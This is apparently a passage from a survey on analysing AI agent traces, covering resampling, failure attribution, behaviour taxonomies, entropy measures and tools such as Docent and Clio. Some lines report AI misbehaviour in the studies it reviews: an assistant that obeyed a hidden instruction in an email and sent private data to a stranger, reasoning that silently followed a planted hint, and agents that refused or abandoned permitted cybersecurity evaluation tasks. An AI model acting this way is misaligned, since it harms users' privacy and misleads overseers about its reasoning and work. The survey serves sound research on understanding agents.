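In both studies, the researchers only had to restore text, because the maths questions involved no tools and the blackmail prompt contained all the emails and ended with the model's reply. A tool call can also change something outside the text. The booking agent, for example, cancelled the old reservation at step 3. If we rerun from step 2 without restoring the database, the agent will find that the reservation is missing, and we will be measuring its reaction to that.

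There are several ways to restore the environment:

- **Snapshots:** The harness saves a copy of the environment at every step, and each continuation starts from its own copy.
- **Replay:** The harness starts from the original environment and repeats the recorded calls up to the cut. This works in τ-bench, where the database tools respond identically to identical calls. The simulated customer needs its conversation history back as well.
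- **Recorded responses:** The harness returns what the tools returned in the original run. This works only until the agent makes a call that isn't in the trace, which is likely to happen soon after its behaviour changes.

Outside services are harder to reset. We can't unsend an email or a payment, and a live flight search may return different fares an hour later. If we run the continuations with the original step on Monday and those without it on Friday, we might mistake a sold-out flight for an effect of the step. Alternating between the two at least exposes both to the same changes. We then measure the step's effect under current conditions, which may differ from those of the original run.

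We also have to decide which part of the step to change. Having the agent reread the same search result tests its reading, repeating the search tests the search service, and substituting a different result tests how the agent would have responded to different facts. Tool calls make replacements easier to compare in one way, because a program can check whether two calls have the same name and inputs. But two different calls may still retrieve the same information.

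Several recent methods rerun agents after changing a step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgenTracer, which creates training data by replaying runs and inserting faults, and REFLECT and CausalFlow, which assess responsibility by altering steps.

### What resampling costs

Consider a run of 60 steps. Continuing after step 5 is the same as continuing before step 6, so each set of continuations serves for two comparisons, and we need about 60 sets of 100. On average, about 30 steps remain after a cut. This makes

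60 × 100 × 30 = 180,000 steps,

or 3,000 times as many as in the original run. At ten seconds per step, they would take 500 hours one after another, though many could run in parallel. Macar and colleagues name cost as the main limitation of resampling and consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

We could make far fewer cuts by starting in the middle of the run. If the agent still succeeds in most continuations from there, the damage came later, and if it nearly always fails, the damage came earlier. Halving the remaining stretch each time would locate the change with about six cuts instead of 60. However, this works only if the chance of success falls once and stays low. If the agent made an error, recovered and then made another, we might find only one of the errors.

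Another option is to resample many runs, with only a few continuations from each step. Macar and colleagues did this with a small model that decided whether to interview a job applicant. For each version of a CV, they collected 500 reasoning traces and ran one continuation from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the chance of an interview after each kind. Among the sentences that strongly lowered that chance, some of the most common described the applicant as overqualified. One continuation gives almost no information about an individual sentence, so this method can't explain a particular decision, but the averages describe how the model tends to decide.

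### Explaining an action from the recorded text

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, need no continuations. They take an action that an agent has already performed and ask which earlier part of the run made it likely. Their method treats each observation or action as a component, shows the model one more component at a time, and records how probable the action has become:

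ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, ..., Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Here a is the action to be explained, C₁ to Cᵢ are the components shown so far, and gᵢ is the gain from component Cᵢ. If the probability of booking flight D were 5% before the model received the search result and 50% afterwards, the gain would be ln 10, or about 2.3. A run of 60 steps has about 120 components, so calculating all the gains takes about 120 calculations and no tool calls.

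The second level looks for the sentences responsible within the components with the highest gains. Each sentence s gets a score with two parts. The drop is the fall in the action's log probability when one removes the sentence from the context, and the hold is the log probability given the sentence alone minus the log probability given the whole context. When we add the two, the terms for the whole context cancel, which leaves

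score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context without s).

A sentence scores highly if it makes the action likely by itself and the remaining text does not.

The method also applies to runs without an obvious error. In one example, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest gain came from an earlier message where the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another, an assistant read an email containing a hidden instruction and sent private data to a stranger. The method identified the email and, within it, the instruction.

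Qian and colleagues tested the method on only eight runs, seven of which they designed themselves. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five had marked counted as correct. The top-ranked sentence was correct in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for two existing methods. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may be only two cases.

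The annotators ran no experiments, so the test measures agreement with careful readers. A high gain also doesn't mean the action depended on that component. Without the first search result, the booking agent would probably have searched again and found the same flight. The method explains why an action became likely, but a customer may want to know whether the action changed how the run ended.

It also requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text, which commercial providers often don't offer.

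### Comparing what an agent did with what it knew

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, need only the trace. They want to produce explanations for ordinary users, and they first turn the trace into a structured report. A language model splits the user's goal into separate requirements, such as "the new flight is on 17 May". For every requirement at every step, the report records three things:

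- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own text supports it
- whether something returned by the environment supports it

Each "yes" must point to a specific place in the trace, and a program discards entries whose pointers don't fit. The program then assigns one of eight labels based on the combination of answers. For example, a requirement is labelled "ungrounded" if the agent treats it as settled without any evidence, and "missed external evidence" if a tool returned the evidence but the agent continues as though the question were open. Finally, the same language model turns the report into prose and may refer only to what is in it.

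In the misread-date example, the agent treats the date as settled. Its own note supports the date, but the search result does not. The scheme's label for this combination is "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues class as agreement between behaviour and evidence. The report would usefully show that no outside evidence supported the date, but it would fail to flag the step as a mismatch.

They produced reports for 548 traces of three agents answering questions from two benchmarks. For 32 of the traces, a person built a reference report by hand. The full method's reports matched 81.6% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the whole report from a single prompt. An entry with even one wrong detail counted as an error. The comparison shows the benefit of dividing up the work, but the model was small (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and a stronger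 one might do much better with a single prompt.

People rated 97% of the resulting explanations positively overall, compared with 31% of the summaries the model wrote directly from the raw trace. They judged 46% of those direct summaries unfaithful to the trace, even though the summaries often seemed reasonably complete. This matters because asking a model to summarise a trace is the obvious way to get an explanation.

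Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that the reports cannot explain anything the trace doesn't record. They also don't try to establish whether the agent's answer was correct. A report can show that an agent cancelled a booking without evidence for the new one, but not how often the run would have ended well if the agent had checked.

### Who or what is at fault?

When a run has failed, researchers often look for a single decisive step. Deng and colleagues define it as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed:

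t* = min { t : step t is wrong, and correcting it would lead to success }.

In the booking run, this is the misreading at step 1. The agent could also have kept the customer's old ticket safe by booking the new flight before cancelling, but that choice came later. Whether booking first would have made the run a success depends on how success is defined, because it would have preserved the ticket but would not have found a seat on 17 May.

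Definitions of the step that changed the outcome vary. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the first incorrect action that contributes to the failure, even if correcting it would not be enough for the run to succeed. Because agents behave randomly, a definition that requires the correction to lead to success also needs a minimum probability of success, which someone has to choose. In the constructed example, reading the date correctly led to success 80% of the time, which may or may not meet that minimum.

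*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find the decisive step by reading a record of the run. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and the model must name the responsible agent and the step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times in a run.

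Deng and colleagues have since reported much higher figures. Their method, DeFA, first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and has a model choose among the listed steps. In one run, an agent had to count the films shared by two rankings. Step 12 retrieved the correct table, step 16 left out a film when comparing the rankings, and step 19 gave the wrong count. DeFA correctly identified step 16.

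They compared DeFA with seven other methods, using three 2026 models as judges. In three of the seven, which come from Zhang and colleagues, the judge reads the whole run at once, checks it step by step, or repeatedly splits it in two and picks the half it thinks contains the error. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Method | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step |
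|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 15–18% | 61–73% | 68–72% |
| Step by step | 22–27% | 59–61% | 66–72% |
| Repeated halving | 32–38% | 61–65% | 64–70% |
| Best of all seven methods for each model | 39–44% | 69–73% | 72% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% | 76–80% |

DeFA's best score on the original benchmark, 52.7%, is a large improvement on 14.2%, though the two studies may have tested their judges under different conditions. Its advantage almost disappears if answers within three steps of the correct one are accepted. By that standard, one of the three models did better when it just read the whole run. So judges often get close to the right step without DeFA, which mainly helps them pick the exact one.

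In the table, the simplest method finds the exact step in about one run in six on Who&When, but in about 70% of runs on Who&When Pro, a newer collection of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The labels are well founded because the inserted error is known to have changed the outcome. But an inserted error may look different from one that an agent makes by itself.

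*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains cues that make the labels predictable. It also reports that on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that saw one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones. The 80% on Who&When Pro is therefore probably too high for ordinary failures.

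Labels for natural failures have a different weakness. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for the decisive step in runs that included airline tasks from a successor to τ-bench. They didn't rerun the agent, so they had to imagine what would have happened after a correction. They had also seen suggestions from three language models, which may have influenced them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. A judge that disagrees with one may occasionally be right.

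*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) finds that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, so a judge could gain accuracy by favouring early steps. The paper proposes methods that return a range of steps, calibrated to contain the error in a chosen share of cases. Reporting a range seems more honest than naming one step when there isn't enough evidence to identify one.

Diagnoses can also be tested by using them to improve agents. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written advice for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own analysis. This shows that the diagnoses were useful, but not that they identified the exact step that changed the outcome, since advice can help without it.

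A judge could narrow down the steps to test by resampling. If the judge's choice is within three steps of the right one, only seven steps need testing. This takes eight cuts and 800 continuations, compared with about 6,000 continuations for a whole run of 60 steps. Based on the Who&When results, the labelled step would fall outside those seven in roughly 30% of runs.

### Runs without a decisive step

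Some runs contain several errors, each of which would have been enough to make the run fail. Suppose that in a different run the booking agent misreads the date at step 1 and charges the wrong card at step 4. Suppose also that it charges the wrong card in 60% of continuations after reading the date correctly. What a correction achieves then depends on what happens to the later steps:

| What we correct | Result if the other error stays | Result if the agent continues freely |
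|---|---|---|
| The date only | Failure | 40% succeed |
| The card only | Failure | 0% succeed |
| Both | Success | 100% succeed |

If we hold the rest of the run fixed, neither error is decisive, because correcting one leaves the other. If the agent continues freely, correcting the date helps, but the agent is still more likely to fail than succeed. Neither result means the errors didn't matter. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with such cases.

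Agents also recover from errors, and then fail for another reason. We can follow this by estimating the chance of success after every step. Write Vₜ for the share of continuations that succeed after step t. The changes from step to step add up to the difference between the start and the end of the run:

V_T − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + ... + (V_T − V_T₋₁).

Suppose the booking agent's chance of success starts at 59% and falls to 10% when it misreads the date. Checking the date again raises the chance to 70%, but the agent then cancels the wrong reservation, which reduces it to zero. The changes are −49, +60 and −70 percentage points, which add up to −59. Naming only the misreading would hide that the agent corrected it, while naming only the cancellation would leave out an earlier error that might cause trouble in the next run.

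Macar and colleagues use the same step-by-step difference in their study of job applications. Unlike KL divergence, this difference shows whether a step helped or did harm. But it doesn't divide responsibility fairly between two errors when either alone would have caused the run to fail. If the first error already reduces the chance of success to zero, the second can't reduce it further, so its measured effect is zero.

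Runs with several errors seem to be common. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a collection of 148 traces in which annotators marked 841 errors, or nearly six per trace, though not every error would have caused a failure on its own. Who&When Pro largely avoids the problem of multiple errors by inserting a controlled error into successful runs, so judges get their highest scores where the idea of a decisive step fits best. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several failure-inducing steps per run and also scores the judge's reasons and its suggestions for what the agent should have done.

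In other runs, no single step stands out. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer parts of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also used the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, 30% less often when it had the hint. Searching one trace for a faulty sentence couldn't reveal that difference, because it consists of second thoughts that the model didn't write down.

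## Describing many runs in a common vocabulary

The missing second thoughts were easy to find because a program can count the word "Wait" in any number of traces, but most behaviour has no such marker. One booking agent might write "let me double-check the date", while another repeats its search without comment. To compare how often they check their work, we first have to describe both agents' behaviour in the same terms.

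### From logs to comparable records

In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared public records of agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in Python software. The agents used 43 harnesses with no common log format, so the researchers needed 45 programs to read the logs. They left out agents whose logs contained only the finished repair, and any whose model, harness or results they couldn't verify.

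A comparable record therefore needs at least the actions with their inputs, the observations in order, the outcome, and the identity of the model and harness. Some questions require more detail, such as what took up the time in each turn. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) told agents to study a code repository within a budget of 12 turns, and GPT-4.1's time per turn rose from about 5 seconds to over 15. Their records don't separate the model's writing time from delays at the provider, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the model was deliberating more.

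The next step is to decide what counts as a unit. Ma and colleagues mostly counted each call to the language model as one unit. For harnesses that run through fixed stages instead of a loop, they counted each whole stage, such as finding the faulty code. They therefore don't compare absolute numbers of turns between the two designs.

A step can also contain several acts. At step 2 of the original booking run, the agent compares fares, applies a rule and makes an offer. A single label would hide two of these. Labelling individual phrases keeps all three, but readers can then disagree about where a phrase begins as well as what to call it.

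A program can assign some labels by matching tool names and commands to categories. Ma and colleagues used six: exploration, modification, testing, navigation, utility and unknown. A general text-search command and a harness's own code-search tool both count as exploration. Labelling the reasoning usually requires a person or a judge.

Every such scheme discards information. A flight search would get the same label whether the agent read the results correctly or misread them, although that difference decided whether the customer had a ticket. The labels are useful for finding runs worth reading, if each one links to the original text.

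### A codebook built from research papers

The most detailed general codebook so far is Act-ONOMY, from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026). Gao, Sun and colleagues built it from descriptions of agents in research papers. They used a language model to extract 780 sentences describing an agent's behaviour from 35 major-conference papers. They set aside 116 sentences from seven papers for testing and rejected 99 from off-topic papers, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers.

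The first version of the codebook took its categories, such as planning and retrieval, from an existing theory of how language agents are organised. The language model then compared each description with the current codebook and suggested an existing category or a new one. Six researchers reviewed the suggestions and could accept or rename a category, propose another, or discard the sentence. After several rounds of merging, they had 10 actions, divided into 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories.

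For example, "ask for clarification from people" is a leaf under the subaction "interact with users", which belongs to the action "grounding". The other nine actions are retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. The final codebook cites only 158 descriptions, or about 1.3 per leaf, so many leaves are based on a single sentence.

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, has a narrower purpose. It sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 modes, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, which they derived by reading traces. Unlike a MAST label, an Act-ONOMY label describes what the agent was doing without judging whether something went wrong. Gao and colleagues see the two taxonomies as complementary, since Act-ONOMY labels could describe what an agent did before a failure.

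Papers are a questionable source for categories of behaviour. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that authors may emphasise what an agent is designed to do and omit low-level behaviour visible only in traces. Some of the cited examples don't describe an agent's behaviour. One under "evaluating" reads "we use GPT-4o as the default evaluator", which describes how researchers scored their results.

The booking agent's airline, for example, requires explicit consent before any change to a reservation, but Act-ONOMY has no leaf for obtaining consent. The agent's first step, looking up the reservation, could be coded in two ways. It gets information the task needs, which suggests "retrieval", but it also calls a structured data service, which the codebook lists under "grounding".

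To test whether the categories fit other agents, Gao and colleagues applied them to 3,455 descriptions from 211 further papers. The actions and subactions stayed fairly stable, but new leaves kept appearing. This suggests that the broad categories cover what researchers write about agents, though not necessarily what new agents do. Users can add their own leaves for unfamiliar behaviour, but this makes counts at that level harder to compare between studies. An alternative is to derive categories from the traces by open-ended clustering.

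### How far readers agree

If two people label the same material differently, counts of the labels mean little. Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading, however, because people will often agree by chance when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if both people assigned labels at random, each at their usual rates. Suppose two people sort 100 booking steps into "reads a record" and "changes a record". Each puts 80 steps in the first category, and they agree on 90. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

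Gao and colleagues measured agreement on several kinds of material. The last row of the table uses Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two readers.

| Material | Readers compared | Action | Subaction | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 sentences from papers, before clarifying definitions | Two people | 0.53 | 0.48 | – |
| 20 sentences from papers, after clarifying them | Two people | 0.87 | 0.72 | – |
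| 20 sentences from papers | Judge and one person | 0.74 | 0.71 | – |
| 90 quotations from traces | People | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 36 quotations from traces | Each of three judges and human labels | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| 523 phrases from 10 traces | Three judges | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The paper's most prominent figures, 0.87 and 0.72, come from a small sample. A kappa of 0.87 on 20 sentences implies about 18 agreements, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.81. The sentences also came from papers, whose authors had already put the behaviour into words. On quotations from traces, people still agreed well about the ten actions, but chose the same subaction only 48% of the time and the same leaf only 30%.

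The three judges agreed with each other about leaves far more than people did, but they agreed with human labels hardly more than people agreed with each other. The judges' agreement therefore doesn't show that they are accurate. They followed the same protocol and may have acquired similar tendencies in training. The comparison also covers only phrases that all three judges selected, so it leaves out disagreements about which phrases to label. Repeated judgements and corrections for judge error help estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but they can't fix a category that people interpret differently.

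Even perfect agreement between annotators would not show that a category measures anything real. Two people could agree on every passage where an agent writes that it is reflecting on its mistakes, yet the agent might continue exactly as before. To show that the "reflecting" label captures more than the agent's wording, we would need evidence from outside the labels, such as a change in the agent's next actions or in its chance of success.

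### Comparing agents and outcomes

Gao and colleagues used Act-ONOMY to compare three agents, using 100 traces of each from the MAST collection. AG2 solved mathematical word problems, while HyperAgent and SWE-agent tried to fix reported software problems. Executing made up 29.5% of the labels for SWE-agent, 20.3% for AG2 and 17.3% for HyperAgent. Reasoning was the most common action for HyperAgent, at 24.0%, compared with 15.7% for SWE-agent. AG2 had the largest share of evaluating labels of the three, at 13.6%.

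These profiles are stable. The researchers repeatedly drew separate sets of 25 traces and measured the distance between the resulting profiles on a scale where 0 means identical. The median distance was 0.06 to 0.07 for two sets from the same agent and 0.15 to 0.24 for sets from different agents. Three judges also ranked the actions in nearly the same order.

But a stable difference between the samples isn't necessarily a difference between the agents. AG2's evaluating may come from its mathematical tasks and its instructions to verify answers, as Gao and colleagues point out. HyperAgent resolved none of the tasks in its sample, so the sample may describe how it behaves when it fails.

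The comparison of successful and failed runs started with two SWE-agent traces. In the failed run, the agent wrote that it should test its changes, noted that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted anyway. The judge described this with four leaves, including "recognize knowledge boundary". None of the four is in the published codebook, so the judge presumably created them, as its instructions allow when no existing leaf fits.

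Gao and colleagues then examined 32 SWE-agent runs, half of them successful. The agent recognised a limit to what it could check and submitted anyway in 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones. Dividing five such runs between the groups at random would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

In the last three turns, "reflecting" made up 9.5% of labels in failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, a difference of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.2). Over whole runs, the shares were almost equal. This is some evidence that the label is related to success, but the sample is small and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The difference may arise only because failing agents have more to reflect on.

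### Runs as graphs

One can also describe how actions are connected instead of counting labels. Graphectory turns a trace into a graph in which nodes are actions and arrows show what the agent did next. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) describes the procedure for software agents. A program standardises the commands, assigns each to a phase (finding the fault, changing the code, checking the change or general work) and merges repeated actions into one node.

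An action's phase depends on context. Running the tests before any change counts as finding the fault, while running them afterwards counts as checking the repair. A loop in the graph shows that the agent returned to an earlier action, which can be hard to notice in a long log.

Jyu and colleagues applied this to 3,973 runs by SWE-agent and OpenHands, another harness for software agents. The raw traces averaged 35,664 lines, and the graphs averaged about 35 nodes and 50 arrows. Most of the reduction comes from replacing each action's text with a short label, since merging repeated actions shrinks the graphs by only about 15% on average. The full text is still available from each node.

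Log length was a poor measure of activity. With Claude 4 as the model, SWE-agent's logs averaged 144,587 lines and OpenHands' logs averaged 2,004, but the OpenHands graphs were larger, at about 60 nodes compared with 46 for SWE-agent.

Five people tried to find runs with particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They answered correctly in 21 of 25 attempts with the graph viewer and in 2 of 25 with a text viewer. Everyone used the text viewer first, and the questions suited a visual display, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary work.

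The order of actions doesn't show which earlier results each action used. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs these dependencies from logs by finding identifiers, file names and other values that a tool returned and that reappear in the inputs to a later call. In the booking run, a reservation number returned at step 0 and used at step 3 would link the lookup to the cancellation. A language model can propose less obvious links, which the system distinguishes from exact matches.

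Such a link shows where a value came from but not whether the agent understood it. If the agent took a flight number from a search result and misread the date, the graph would still contain a normal link from the search to the booking.

AgentTrails also aligns several runs of a task. It compares tool calls by their tool, their inputs and outputs, their neighbours in the graph and the earlier results they depend on. It merges similar calls from different runs into one node and records how many runs contain that node. If most booking runs check the fare before cancelling and a few don't, the runs that skip the check appear as a rarely used branch. Nobody has yet shown how reliable this alignment is. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in their similarity measure need tuning, and that they haven't tested the method on very long traces or large collections.

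### Sequences and entropy

A simpler method counts n-grams, which are short sequences of n tool calls. Zhuo and Liu name pairs of calls made by an agent that reads code. They call viewing a file's outline and then some of its lines "zoom in", and reading two adjoining passages "close read". They used 408 runs, with one tool call per turn to make the pairs comparable. The names depend on that agent's seven tools, so another agent would need its own list.

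Entropy reduces the variety of calls or runs to a single number. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, calculates it as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of each tool, action or complete sequence. The result is in bits. It is zero when everything is the same and increases with variety. For example, take four short booking runs, in two of which the agent finds no suitable seat:

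| Run | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | look up → search → cancel → book |
| 2 | look up → search → book → cancel |
| 3 | look up → search → search → search |
| 4 | look up → search → search → search |

Of the 16 calls, 8 are searches, 4 are lookups, 2 are cancellations and 2 are bookings. The tool entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

There are three different sequences, with shares of ¼, ¼ and ½, so the trajectory entropy is

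¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.

If the agent had cancelled first in run 2 as well, the trajectory entropy would fall to 1 bit, but the tool entropy would stay at 1.75 bits because it ignores order. The trajectory entropy would also be 1 bit if the agent had booked first in both runs, which would protect the customer's ticket. Counting pairs of calls would distinguish the two orders.

Trajectory entropy also depends on the number of runs. It can't exceed 2 bits for four runs, and 100 long runs that all differ in some detail always give log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The measure is therefore of little use for long runs unless we first group similar sequences, which again requires deciding what counts as similar.

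Arigbabu's own test shows how the format of a record can determine the result. Two versions of an agent that writes study plans, built with different software and models, had identical entropies for actions, tools and trajectories. The study had converted both sets of logs into the same five-part planning trace, so each run contained the same five actions. Arigbabu acknowledges that the matching entropies are not evidence that the agents behaved identically.

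### When one signal has different meanings

Ma and colleagues compared 64,380 runs from 126 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. They described every configuration by 16 measures, including the mix of actions, the length of runs and the frequency of errors. They condensed these into three composite measures and grouped the configurations with k-means, a method that assigns each item to the group with the nearest average.

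| Type | Configurations | Median turns | Share of exploration in the first quarter of a run | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-exploratory | 24 | 44 | 18% | 42.1% |
| Iterative-moderate | 21 | 37 | 42% | 57.6% |
| Broad-diverse | 48 | 40 | 34% | 49.8% |
| Compact-linear | 8 | 10 | 32% | 42.1% |
| Compact-frontloaded | 25 | 14 | 96% | 46.3% |

The number of types is partly a choice. Four types scored higher than five on a standard measure of how well groups are separated (0.40 compared with 0.32), but Ma and colleagues kept five because four would have merged agents that find the relevant code before editing with those that alternate between editing and testing. The types also predict success poorly. Configurations of the broad-diverse type resolved anywhere from almost none of the problems to 77%.

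Their more important result is that how a measure relates to success can depend on the configuration. For each configuration, they compared the runs that resolved a problem with those that didn't. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a lower value than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, minus the probability that it has a higher value. For the share of turns that produce an error, this difference was positive in 47 configurations, negative in 48 and zero in 24, so successful runs tended to have a lower share of errors in some configurations and a higher share in others.

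If errors were unrelated to success, chance would decide the sign each time and would also produce an even split. I², which estimates the share of variation between configurations that exceeds sampling noise, is better evidence. It was 69% for the error rate, so at least some of the disagreement is probably real. Ma and colleagues suggest that errors accompany persistent repair in a tight cycle of editing and testing, but show that the agent is stuck in a long exploratory run. They didn't test this explanation, and they acknowledge that differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern.

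It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the harness. When Ma and colleagues held the model fixed, changing the harness greatly altered the mix of actions. The harness explained 64% of the variation in how run length related to success, compared with 10% for the model's family. For the error rate, the harness explained about 36%, but randomly shuffled harness labels explained 33% on average across the measures. They accept that they can't attribute the disagreement about errors to either the harness or the model.

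Run length was among the more consistent signals. Shorter runs were associated with success in 111 configurations, and longer runs in only 4. Testing after a change was less consistent, associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33. A rule learned from one agent should therefore be checked on a second agent before anyone uses it to judge the second agent's runs.

The label "search" would be correct for all of a booking agent's repeated searches, but they might be careful work if the tool returns one page of flights at a time, and a sign of confusion if it returns every flight at once.

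## Finding patterns that were not specified in advance

An analyst can give the two kinds of repeated search separate labels only after thinking of the difference between them. Reading every trace to find behaviours nobody has thought of is rarely practical. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) collected 6,390 traces of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, many of them over 10,000 words long. If the traces averaged 10,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than 4,000 hours. Language models therefore do most of the reading, first to find a candidate pattern and then to count how often it occurs.

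### From traces to a rubric

Suppose an airline has 1,000 runs of its booking agent and wants to know what tends to go wrong. The usual procedure has six stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question each trace | One trace and a question | A short answer, such as "cancelled the old booking, then found no seat" | The answer omits a detail or invents one |
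| Group the answers | All the answers | Sets of similar answers | Similar wording brings different behaviours together |
| Name the groups | Answers from each group | A name, such as "cancels before securing a new seat" | The name fits the answers sampled but not the others |
| Write a rubric | The name and some full traces | A criterion with rules for borderline cases | The criterion is too broad or too narrow |
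| Apply the rubric | Every trace | A yes or no for each run | The judge overlooks cases or reports false ones |
| Check by hand | A sample of the judge's decisions | Error rates and corrections | People check only the "yes" decisions |

The early stages can miss many cases without spoiling the result. Suppose the agent cancels too early in 40 of the 1,000 runs. The answers mention this for 24 of them, and the grouping puts 18 of those together and the other six in a group about sold-out flights. Eighteen is well below the true count, but 18 examples are enough to write a rubric. A judge that applies the rubric to the full traces could then find all 40, but one that sees only the answers could correctly identify at most 24.

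The first question matters because the later stages work from its answers. If the question is "What went wrong?", the answers will probably mention early cancellation only in runs where the new booking then failed. If a seat was still available, the customer got a ticket, so the answer would probably leave out the order of events. Asking for every change to a record, in order, would reveal early cancellation in both kinds of run.

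*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people read some traces before automating anything. The guide pools the experience of several evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It suggests sampling runs of different lengths and outcomes, runs that nearly reached a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

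In their worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read some low-scoring runs and found that agents sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words like "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed those worded differently. The researchers then wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and a judge's labels matched a researcher's 99.0% of the time.

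While checking these labels, they noticed agents dismissing tasks as unsolvable and abandoning them, so they widened one category to include this behaviour. They then compared the revised judge with the same human-labelled set. This was a useful check for mistakes in the revision, but it was not an independent test because the set had already influenced the rubric.

### Docent

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce released Docent, a tool for this kind of work. In an early demonstration, Docent identified software packages that GPT-4o had tried to use on the InterCode benchmark but that were missing from its environment. Adding them raised the share of tasks GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%, so the original score had partly reflected the missing packages. The example is still useful, although GPT-4o is now an old model, because the researchers tested the diagnosis by fixing the problem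 and running the agent again.

In Docent's present form, a coding agent turns the user's question into a short program called an Analysis Plan. The program combines query steps, which select or count records by fixed rules, with reading steps, which send text to a language model. Transluce gives an example that covers the first few stages in the table:

1. A query selects 100 traces.
2. A reading step questions each trace in a separate call to the model.
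3. Another query collects the 100 answers into one list.
4. A final reading step sends the whole list to the model, which groups the answers.

The program can then do another reading with the group names as the permitted labels. It can also split a group into more specific ones. Transluce offers separate tools for counting a behaviour, which help users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a judge, using human labels as a guide.

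Users can inspect each step and can choose to approve each reading step before it runs. When someone runs a program again, Docent reuses the stored results of any step that hasn't changed. This saves money, but it means getting the same groups twice is not evidence that the grouping is stable.

### Clio and its successors

In 2024, *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, had described a similar procedure for ordinary conversations. The aim was to learn how people used the company's Claude models without staff reading the conversations. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with. Clio converts the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and groups them with k-means. A model then names the groups, and Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories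 to thousands of narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model omits private details from its answers and from its descriptions of the groups. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. The minimum group size protects individuals but also removes anything that only one or two people did, however serious it was.

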